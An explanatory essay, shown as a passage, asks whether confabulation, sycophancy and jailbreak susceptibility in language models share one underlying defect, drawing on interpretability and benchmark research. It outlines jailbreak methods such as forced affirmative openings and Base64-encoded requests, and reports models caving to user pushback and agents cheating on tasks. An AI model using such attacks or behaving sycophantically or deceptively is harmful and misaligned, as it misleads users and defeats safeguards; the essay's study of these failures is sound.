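# Are honesty failures and jailbreak susceptibility the same underlying defect?

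## What are these failures, and what would make them one defect?

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model will continue any text but doesn't behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, using example conversations and rewards for the answers that raters prefer. Assistants made this way handle most questions usefully, but they fail in some well-documented ways. They invent facts, drop correct answers when a user objects, and carry out harmful requests that they would refuse if the wording were plainer.

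Different researchers have mostly studied these failures with different tests. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, say that even invented facts and excessive agreement are studied by largely separate communities that use incompatible terms. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, proposed that all these failures stem from over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so sacrifices truth or safety. If that is right, one repair might fix them all. But "the same defect" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

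### Three failures in one assistant

Suppose a user asks a small chat assistant which club a footballer played for. The footballer does not exist, but the assistant names a club and a season anyway. Next the user asks for the capital of Australia. The assistant answers Canberra, the user objects that it is surely Sydney, and the assistant apologises and agrees. Then the user asks plainly for instructions for making something dangerous, and the assistant refuses. When the user rewords the request without changing its content, the assistant provides the instructions.

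In each case, the user received something that a better assistant would have withheld, but the cases differ in other ways. The assistant had no fact to give about the footballer, whereas it had just stated the fact about Australia. The dangerous instructions may be correct, which is what would make them harmful.

The invented football career is a confabulation, but people use that word inconsistently. Hallucination is the broader term, covering any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Confabulation in the narrow sense is a hallucination in which the model lacks the knowledge and invents an answer instead of admitting the gap. NIST, the US standards agency, treats the two words as equivalent. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for the narrow sense, which is closer to the word's clinical origin in false accounts that fill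 gaps in a patient's memory. They test for confabulation by rephrasing the question without adding hints and varying the instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, it had the knowledge, and they call the error a semantic illusion. People make this kind of error too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", though they know the story is about Noah. If the model gets every version wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. About ten paraphrases give fairly stable labels, but one more paraphrase might always succeed, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper bound on how often the model can't retrieve the answer.

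*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as false content that a model generates despite having access to the correct facts. That is nearly the opposite of confabulation, which *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), a study of how small models respond to questions they can't answer, describes as a reconstruction that the model does not detect as wrong. So although both papers concern made-up answers and refusals, they may well be about different failures. They also use "refusal" differently. Kazei uses it for declining to answer for lack of knowledge, while Mahmoud and colleagues use it for turning down harmful requests. It would be clearer to call the first abstention and keep "refusal" for the second.

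Sycophancy means siding with users or flattering them when being truthful would require something else, and *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) defines it in much the same way. It is easier to measure when there is a right answer to check against, as in the Canberra case, than when there isn't, as with empty praise. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model moves from a correct answer to an incorrect one under pushback, and calls this regressive sycophancy. The pushback needn't contain an argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

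Some of those flips probably have little to do with pleasing anyone. A model that guessed the first time may change its answer because it doesn't know the right one, so the measured sycophancy is partly missing knowledge. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) screens for this by measuring sycophancy only on multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. Such a screen is close to indispensable for testing whether sycophancy and confabulation are the same thing, because without it the two measurements overlap by construction.

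A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it refuses when asked plainly. If the model complies with the plain request, no jailbreak is needed because there is no safeguard to get around. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model fulfils under attack. A lower rate is safer.

### Honesty and accuracy

People tend to call all false output dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate two comparisons that this runs together. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral wording and take its consistent answer as its belief, *B*. They then put the model under pressure to assert something else, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone with a reason to mislead, and record the statement, *S*. With *T* for the truth:

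- the model is inaccurate if *B* ≠ *T*;
- the model lies if *S* ≠ *B*, in a setting where the statement would mislead someone.

"Belief" here means only a stable answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are no guide to current systems, but they show that knowing more does not by itself make a model's statements match its beliefs.

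It is hard to say whether the assistant that names a club for an invented footballer is being dishonest, because often there is no belief *B* for its statement to contradict. Ren and colleagues mark such cases as "no belief" and do not count them as lies. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a wrong answer to an ordinary trivia question is more likely to be made up than to reflect a false belief learned in training. Sincerely reporting a learned false belief would be an honest mistake, but whether a made-up answer is honest depends on how the question is understood. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a question put to an uncertain agent can be a request for its best guess, for what it holds to be true, or for its degree of confidence. Naming a random club is an honest reply to a request for a best guess, but a much less honest reply to "do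 you know?", particularly if the model internally represents the name as unfamiliar.

The Canberra case looks worse for the assistant because it had the answer. If it still represents Canberra as correct while it outputs Sydney, then *S* ≠ *B*, which is the pattern of a lie regardless of intent. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites one study that found this pattern, with late layers of the model overriding a representation that was already correct. Alternatively, the objection may have changed the representation itself and in effect persuaded the model. That would make the model gullible, which is a different problem from dishonesty. Ren and colleagues try to rule out this possibility by excluding prompts that claim "new evidence", since these might shift the belief they are trying to hold fixed.

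Jailbreaks don't fit on this map, because a model that gives true instructions for something dangerous is both accurate and honest. Shi and colleagues' taxonomy of misleading outputs includes hallucination and sycophancy but not jailbreaks. So if one defect underlies all three failures, it would have to be something more general than dishonesty that sometimes results in it. That makes over-compliance the natural candidate.

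### The parts that researchers measure

Outputs alone won't show whether these failures are one defect. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and be completing a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief serves. Researchers examine the model's internals because the output is the same in all three cases.

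Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei examined most closely, has 28 layers and a vector of 2,048 entries. After the last layer, one matrix multiplication converts the vector into scores for about 152,000 possible next tokens.

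Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in each layer, carry information from one token to another. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) traces how an older model, GPT-2 Medium, completes a sentence in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to somebody. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal against Robert into the residual stream. This signal turns the mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to into the prediction, away from Robert, so they copy "Matthew". A chain of parts like this is called a circuit.

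The other kind of machinery is the MLP block, which works on one token at a time. Given the vector *x*, it computes

*z* = σ(*W*gate *x*) ⊙ (*W*up *x*)

and adds *W*down *z* to the residual stream. The *W*s are learned matrices, σ is a simple non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of *z* is one neuron. Its output is a fixed column of *W*down, scaled by how active the neuron is, so turning a neuron up or down always pushes the residual stream along the same line.

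Such a line is called a direction, and researchers look for directions along which a property such as truth or refusal varies. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's vector as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary of directions. Each item is called a feature, and many features have a readable meaning. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that are active almost exclusively on names familiar to the model, and others that are active almost exclusively on unfamiliar names.

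To find out whether a property is present in the activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector as input. They often score it by AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Probe results are easy to overinterpret. Kazei trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B was about to answer correctly, then compared it with classifiers given only the question and labels for its topic and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best of them by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, so most of the information it appeared to find about the model could have come from the question. Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

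That takes an intervention, such as steering or ablation. Steering adds a direction *d*, scaled by a strength α, to the activations *x*, giving *x* + α*d*. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku normally declines to answer which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unknown to it. When the researchers switched on features for "known answer", the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. Ablation instead removes part of the computation. Mahmoud and colleagues set one head's output to zero and measure how far the log-probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fall. If the wrong answer's log-probability falls more, the head was supporting that answer.

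### Four claims

In the loosest sense, failures are "the same defect" if they share a cause in training. Next-token prediction is one candidate, because it rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. Another is human feedback, because raters may prefer answers that please them. If one ingredient of training causes all three failures, they should change together when developers change it, and none should appear before it is introduced. Timing complicates this claim, because a base model can already make up facts, whereas a jailbreak needs refusals to get around, and those come largely from post-training. Even a proven common cause would leave open how closely the failures are related, since one reward can produce several separate habits.

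A more concrete claim is that the failures share components, meaning that the same heads or neurons take part in all of them. If so, the components that matter for each failure should overlap more than they would by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks all *N* heads by importance for each task and keeps the top √*N*. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is 32 per task, and two random sets of 32 would share one head on average.

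Overlap above chance is still weak evidence of a shared defect, because some components are active in nearly every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all six. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Overlap between individual neurons is better evidence, because neuron-level circuits are much more specific to a task. The claim that the three failures are one defect fails if they share no more components than any three unrelated tasks do, or if removing the shared components changes only one of the failures.

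Taken literally, over-compliance also requires one internal signal that pushes all three failures the same way. Strengthening the signal should make the model confabulate more, give in to users more and fulfil more harmful requests, and weakening it should reduce all three. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction by multiplying a small fixed set of neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and recording how far the model went along with false premises, misleading context, pushback and harmful requests. An opposite effect on any one failure, or no effect, would refute the claim for that signal. For a positive result to count, scaling an equal number of random neurons should not have the same effect, and the model should still function normally, since general damage to a model may also stop it from refusing.

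The answer may also differ from model to model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions and found that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a fairly unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents them more distinctly. If even sycophancy does not always have a unified representation, it seems unlikely that all three failures share a single signal in every model.

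Developers care most about the claim that the failures have a common fix, so that training or editing a model against one reduces the others. This is the easiest claim to test, but also the easiest to misjudge. A useless model that declines everything will never confabulate, cave in or fall to a jailbreak, so any test has to include harmless requests and questions the model can answer. Some fixes also bypass the supposed defect. A search engine might stop the assistant inventing football careers by filling the gap in its knowledge, but there is no reason to expect that to make jailbreaks harder. The informative tests use fixes aimed at the tendency itself. If such a fix leaves the other failures unchanged or makes them worse, there is no common fix of that kind. The failures could still have a common cause, since later training can patch one symptom very narrowly.

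Of the four, the single signal is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "one defect". Interpretability papers most often report shared components, and the difference between these two claims causes much of the confusion.

### Why a shared part is not a shared defect

Suppose an attention head writes the vector *w* into the residual stream. Let *a* be a direction that makes false answers more likely, and *r* one that makes refusals more likely. The head's contribution to false answers is roughly the dot product *w·a*, and its contribution to refusals is roughly *w·r*. If both are large in magnitude, the head will show up as important for both behaviours, but whether there is one defect depends on their signs. Over-compliance requires *w·a* to be positive and *w·r* to be negative, so that the same head promotes made-up answers and suppresses refusals. If both are positive, removing the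 head reduces false answers and refusals, which makes the model more truthful but easier to jailbreak.

Mahmoud and colleagues report something like this second pattern in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The heads that supported false answers overlapped notably with the heads that supported refusing harmful requests, and steering the model towards truth weakened its refusals. The weakened refusals are evidence against a common defect, at least for hallucination as they define it, even though the overlap alone might seem to support one.

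Merullo and colleagues found a milder version in tasks unrelated to safety. They compared the sentence about the ring with questions about the colours of objects on a table, and 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were the same for both tasks. The inhibition heads, which are vital for the ring sentence, are also active on the colour questions but slightly hurt performance there. Replacing their output with activity from another prompt improved the model's margin for the right colour by 1 to 3%. The overlap was still meaningful, because an intervention based on it worked as predicted. When the researchers used their knowledge of the ring circuit to adjust four heads, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

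*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined three modes of sycophancy and found that they draw on largely the same heads, though 26 of the 96 heads tested disrupted particular modes more than others when ablated. One mode had no dedicated head, yet injecting a few directions could still produce nearly all of its behaviour. A behaviour can therefore be simple to steer even when its computation is spread across components that many other behaviours use.

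The reverse inference also fails, because different heads can do much the same job. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models keep track of which objects are in which box. It compared texts that describe a box's contents with texts that narrate moving an object into the box. In one group of heads, the circuits for the two kinds of text had little in common, but swapping that group's activity from one circuit into the other mostly preserved the right answer.

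## Do models that fail in one way also fail in the others?

If over-compliance is a single trait that varies between models, models that are easier to jailbreak should also confabulate more and cave in more often, so ranking models by each failure should give similar orders. To test this without looking inside the models, researchers run many of them through several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the replies, and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together, 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises.

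No published comparison seems to score a large group of models on refusals, truthfulness and sycophancy together. The largest comparison leaves out sycophancy, and studies of sycophancy tend to cover only a handful of models. The available evidence therefore compares two failures at a time, and the best-measured pair gives little support for a common trait.

### Refusal and truthfulness

For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. Five measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard measures how often it answers harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC covers health questions where the harm depends on context, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth. The models range from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such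 as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but don't include the strongest current systems.

Raw pass rates are awkward to compare, so the researchers borrowed item response theory from the design of human aptitude tests. It models the probability that model *m* gives the safe answer to item *j* as

*P* = σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ₘ − *b*ⱼ)),

where *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The remaining term, *θ*ₘ, is the model's ability. On a refusal benchmark, "ability" just means a tendency to refuse.

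This gave each model eight ability scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a few hidden quantities that would reproduce the correlations among the eight. One factor should be enough if a single trait governed all eight scores, but it explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Their statistical checks give conflicting results on whether the third factor is needed, but clearly rule out a single one.

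The strongest factor is refusal strictness. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless ones. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. TruthfulQA belongs to another factor, labeled truthfulness, and the correlation between the two factors is 0.01. With 134 models, a correlation as small as 0.17 would have been statistically significant. Taken at face value, this result means that a model's strictness about harm does not predict its truthfulness.

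The 0.01 isn't a clean comparison of truthfulness with refusal, because one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor is Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark allows a more direct comparison. It tests whether refusals survive changes of style, and is the closest thing in the suite to a jailbreak test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on it correlates at −0.56 with ability on TruthfulQA. If over-compliance caused both failures, the correlation should be positive, but models that refused disguised requests more reliably tended to give fewer truthful answers.

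TruthfulQA is a poor stand-in for confabulation, though, because a model that repeats a myth may have learned it as fact, while a model that confabulates makes up something it never learned. The scoring is also rough, since it depends on how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. When the researchers collected answers from the same models again, the typical model's TruthfulQA scores changed on 25% of items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Averaging over 817 questions removes much of that noise, but not any bias in the scoring rule.

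Models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse other kinds too. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied factor analysis to results on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. It found one dominant factor across different kinds of harm and inferred that models refuse them all through a shared mechanism. That may be true, but correlations across models can't establish it, because a developer that trains hard against one kind of harm probably trains hard against the others.

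### Sycophancy

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) comes closest to measuring all three failures in one dataset. Keough gave 350 adversarial prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini and had a Gemini model rate the 8,830 replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40, as we would expect if over-compliance caused both. However, whether the model refused or complied explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores.

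But both figures compare replies, not models. Sycophantic replies are more likely to be untruthful, which could hold even if the most sycophantic model were the most truthful overall. Some of this link also comes from the rating scale, which gives the worst truthfulness score to replies that invent facts or agree with the user's errors, and agreeing with a user's errors is sycophancy. Measuring compliance is a problem too, because five of the seven prompt categories don't ask for a harmful act, so there is often nothing to refuse.

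The instructions may inflate the figures further. Some replies came from models told to challenge false premises, an instruction that cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. If it also made replies more truthful, pooling them with the rest would raise the correlation even without a shared defect. But the overlap in the scale can't easily explain why the correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness grew from 0.30 in Gemini 2.0 to 0.50 in Gemini 3.0, since the scale stayed the same.

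The results by prompt category suggest otherwise. The models were much more willing to flatter users than to help them act unethically. Their sycophancy scores averaged 3.27 when users demanded praise, compared with 1.72 when users proposed unethical acts.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares languages instead of models. For each model, it correlates accuracy in six languages with a measure of sycophancy meant to exclude answers that change because the model lacks knowledge. The correlations were consistently positive, and the correlation for Qwen on one knowledge test was 0.878. So models tended to be more sycophantic in the languages where they were more accurate. If ignorance and sycophancy were the same weakness, we would expect the reverse. With only six languages, however, an ordinary correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

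### How declining creates a correlation

Two failures might be strongly correlated across models only because some models decline more prompts than others. Suppose a model hallucinates on 30% of factual questions and fulfils 40% of harmful requests under attack. If its developer makes it decline 20% of all prompts at random, hallucinations fall to 0.8 × 30% = 24% and attack success falls to 0.8 × 40% = 32%. Both rates fall by a fifth because declining a prompt prevents either failure, even if the two have nothing else in common.

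Now take several copies of this model that differ only in how often they decline:

| Prompts declined at random | Hallucinations, all questions | Attack success | Hallucinations, attempted answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 24% | 32% | 30% | 80% |
| 40% | 18% | 24% | 30% | 60% |

Across these copies, hallucination and attack success correlate perfectly. This correlation is misleading, because the last two columns show that the hallucination rate among attempted answers hasn't changed and that the model has become less useful.

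Counting only attempted answers removes the effect of random declining, but not of selective declining. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark. On one factual task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among attempted answers, but it wrongly declined 56.77% of the questions that had answers. Declining at random would not have lowered that rate, so if declining helped, the model must have skipped questions it was more likely to get wrong. That is a useful skill, but a ranking by hallucination rate alone would not show how many answerable questions the model declined.

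Safety scores are just as easy to change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, with no change to their weights. If a model had refused an item with *a* = 1 half the time, a shift of that size would raise its chance of refusing to about 84%.

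Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Its index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. This prevents a model from getting the top score by refusing everything, but the index alone doesn't show which of the two rates changed.

### How capability creates a correlation

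A more capable model may do better on two safety tests because both partly test knowledge or reasoning. Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They scored many models on ordinary capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, as a measure of general capability. They then correlated this measure with scores on each safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

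Partial correlation is the standard way to remove such an influence. If *x* and *y* are two safety scores and *z* is capability, the correlation between *x* and *y* with capability held fixed is

*r*xy·z = (*r*xy − *r*xz *r*yz) / √((1 − *r*xz²)(1 − *r*yz²)).

Capability can account for all of the correlation between resisting jailbreaks and avoiding hallucination. Suppose the two correlate at 0.64 across models, and each correlates at 0.8 with capability. The partial correlation, which controls for capability, is then (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0. If the two correlated at 0.50 instead, the partial correlation would be −0.14/0.36, or about −0.39. Among equally capable models, those that resisted jailbreaks better would then tend to hallucinate more, despite the positive raw correlation.

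In MASK, training compute correlates positively with accuracy (0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60). If nothing else connected accuracy and honesty, compute would produce a correlation between them of roughly −0.52, the product of those two figures. A study that compared jailbreak resistance with "truthfulness" could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether its test measured what models know or whether they say what they believe.

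Capability might also explain the −0.56 correlation between TruthfulQA and the test of disguised requests. It would account for the whole correlation if it correlated at 0.8 with TruthfulQA and at −0.7 with resistance to disguised requests. This remains possible because none of the eight benchmarks in that factor analysis tests capability. The near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness could also hide a positive link, if capability makes models more truthful but less strict.

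*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on capability tests and safety benchmarks for agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. In a rank-based analysis, the main component weighted two capability tests at −0.72 and −0.78 and refusal of harmful agent tasks at +0.38, so more capable models tended to be somewhat less safe on that measure. But the component was no stronger than might arise in random data, and the paper does not infer an underlying safety factor. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when more models were added.

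Small panels easily produce such false patterns. With *n* models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds *t*/√(*t*² + *n* − 2), where *t* is the critical value of Student's distribution. For 12 models, *t* is 2.23 and the threshold is about 0.58, or about 0.60 if capability is held fixed. A correlation of 0.58 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.87.

These thresholds assume that the models are independent, which they are not. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so adding another one provides less evidence than adding an unrelated model.

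### The newest models

Public scores for the strongest current models are too incomplete to settle the question. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives jailbreak and cheating rates for three models released in November 2026. The jailbreak rate is the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

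| Model | Jailbreaks, chemical weapons | Jailbreaks, biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column. Cheating isn't one of the three failures, but it is related to dishonesty, so the agreement is of some interest. However, three models are far too few to establish a correlation, and two of them come from the same developer. Gray Swan also tests sycophancy, but the headline results for its four newest model reports include only one sycophancy figure, 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and no jailbreak figure for that model.

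OpenAI and Anthropic models also did better than xAI and Google models in separate tests of jailbreak resistance and cheating, though the models differed between the two tests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes jailbreak tests of four models under identical conditions in July. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. On Gray Swan's cheating test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Perhaps some companies put more work into both problems, in which case the scores would agree even if the problems had nothing in common inside a model.

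Hallucination may not follow this pattern. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that developers who tried GPT-6.2 noticed more hallucination. If they are right, a model family with very low jailbreak rates got worse on another of the three failures. But users' impressions are much weaker evidence than a benchmark.

Developers' own reports don't easily show whether models that fail in one way also fail in the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and hallucinations in separate chapters, and its hallucination chapter examines cases that users had flagged. These cases help track one company's progress, but other developers can't readily run the same test. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on 56 models, but has left sycophancy for a future version of its index.

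Jailbreak scores for commercial products may also not describe the model at all, because developers often add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or replies. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test involving requests to evade biological screening. An early variant of the model rarely refused with the classifiers switched off, while variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

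A leaderboard that tested only the production version, with its classifiers, would have given the early model a perfect score, even though the model itself mostly failed to refuse. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without classifiers but tests proprietary models through their developers' services. A correlation across its whole list would therefore partly reflect which models came with classifiers.

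## Does training create all three failures for the same reason?

Developers train their models in similar ways, so the failures could be correlated across models without sharing a cause. Researchers usually explain each failure separately. Models guess because training and grading favour a guess over "I don't know". They flatter users because people prefer replies that agree with them. Jailbreaks work because safety training conflicts with other goals and covers too few kinds of input. Rewarding models for satisfying users is the most obvious possible common cause and explains part of each failure, but it doesn't explain guessing by models that have never interacted with users, or attacks that don't rely on persuasion.

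### Guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining and an easier task, judging whether a statement is true. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can do this task by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. If it makes many mistakes as a judge, it must also generate many false statements:

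err ≥ 2 err*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err*c* is the rate of misjudgments on an even mix of true statements and random false ones. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model with this miscalibration could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

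A base model will invent birthdays even if its training text contains no errors. How often it does so depends on what share of birthdays appear only once in that text. If 20% do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such one-off details with recurring patterns such as grammar, which don't force errors in this way.

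Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40, but if it guesses, it will on average score 70 and make 30 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

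They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the model that guesses would now score −20 on average, while the one that abstains would still score 60. This shows what a model that maximizes its score would do. It doesn't measure how much of any real assistant's hallucination comes from developers training towards such benchmarks.

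### Flattery

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used 23 features to predict which of two replies a human rater had preferred. The predictions were right for 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing, and matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which reply the rater preferred.

The researchers also tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant during reinforcement learning against a preference model, which scores replies by how much raters would like them. The assistant became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's taste and to change factual answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. Its developers had trained it only to be helpful, not to refuse harmful requests, so sycophancy can grow in a model that has no safeguard for a jailbreak to get around.

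*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later found a weaker preference for agreement. It graded replies in three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. Human preferences therefore encourage agreement in some cases but don't uniformly reward flattery.

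### Jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work starts from them. One is competing objectives, meaning that safety training can conflict with the model's other training. An attacker might tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text, a refusal would very rarely follow that opening, and pretraining favours likely continuations.

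The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training never covered. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) gives the example of a request written in Base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining attacks that a model can resist individually.

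Both reasons are plausible, but neither is fully established. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for the failures are not sufficiently understood.

### Is a satisfied user the common cause?

The idea that training rewards models for satisfying users fits flattery best. It also fits jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, because they rely on the pressure to follow harmless instructions, which comes from training the model to be helpful. Rewarding user satisfaction may even encourage some guessing, because a rater who can't check which club a footballer played for might well prefer a confident answer to "I don't know."

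Rewards from users can't explain why base models guess, because base models haven't received any. The neurons that Gao and colleagues link to over-compliance already predict hallucinations in base models, which also suggests that the guessing starts in pretraining.

After pretraining, the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe comes from grading answers against a known correct one. Under such grading, a model that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but switches to Sydney when the user objects would lose the point it had earned. Accuracy grading therefore encourages confabulation but discourages sycophancy, so at least this cause of confabulation can't be the cause of sycophancy.

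The Base64 attack doesn't fit either. It works because the safeguard fails to recognize the request, and it contains no flattery, false claim or appeal to helpfulness. Even if the attack also depends on the model's tendency to comply once the safeguard has failed, it is hard to call that tendency the defect, because an assistant needs it to answer any harmless question.

A broader version of the theory is that training rewards giving an answer over withholding one. This covers more cases, including guessing by base models, which learn from text made up mostly of assertions. But it explains correct answers just as well as failures. It also gives little guidance on how to fix the failures, because penalizing wrong guesses, changing the preference data and widening the coverage of safety training are quite different fixes.

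### Does sycophancy come from post-training?

If rewarding satisfied users caused sycophancy, base models should show little of it. Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about this.

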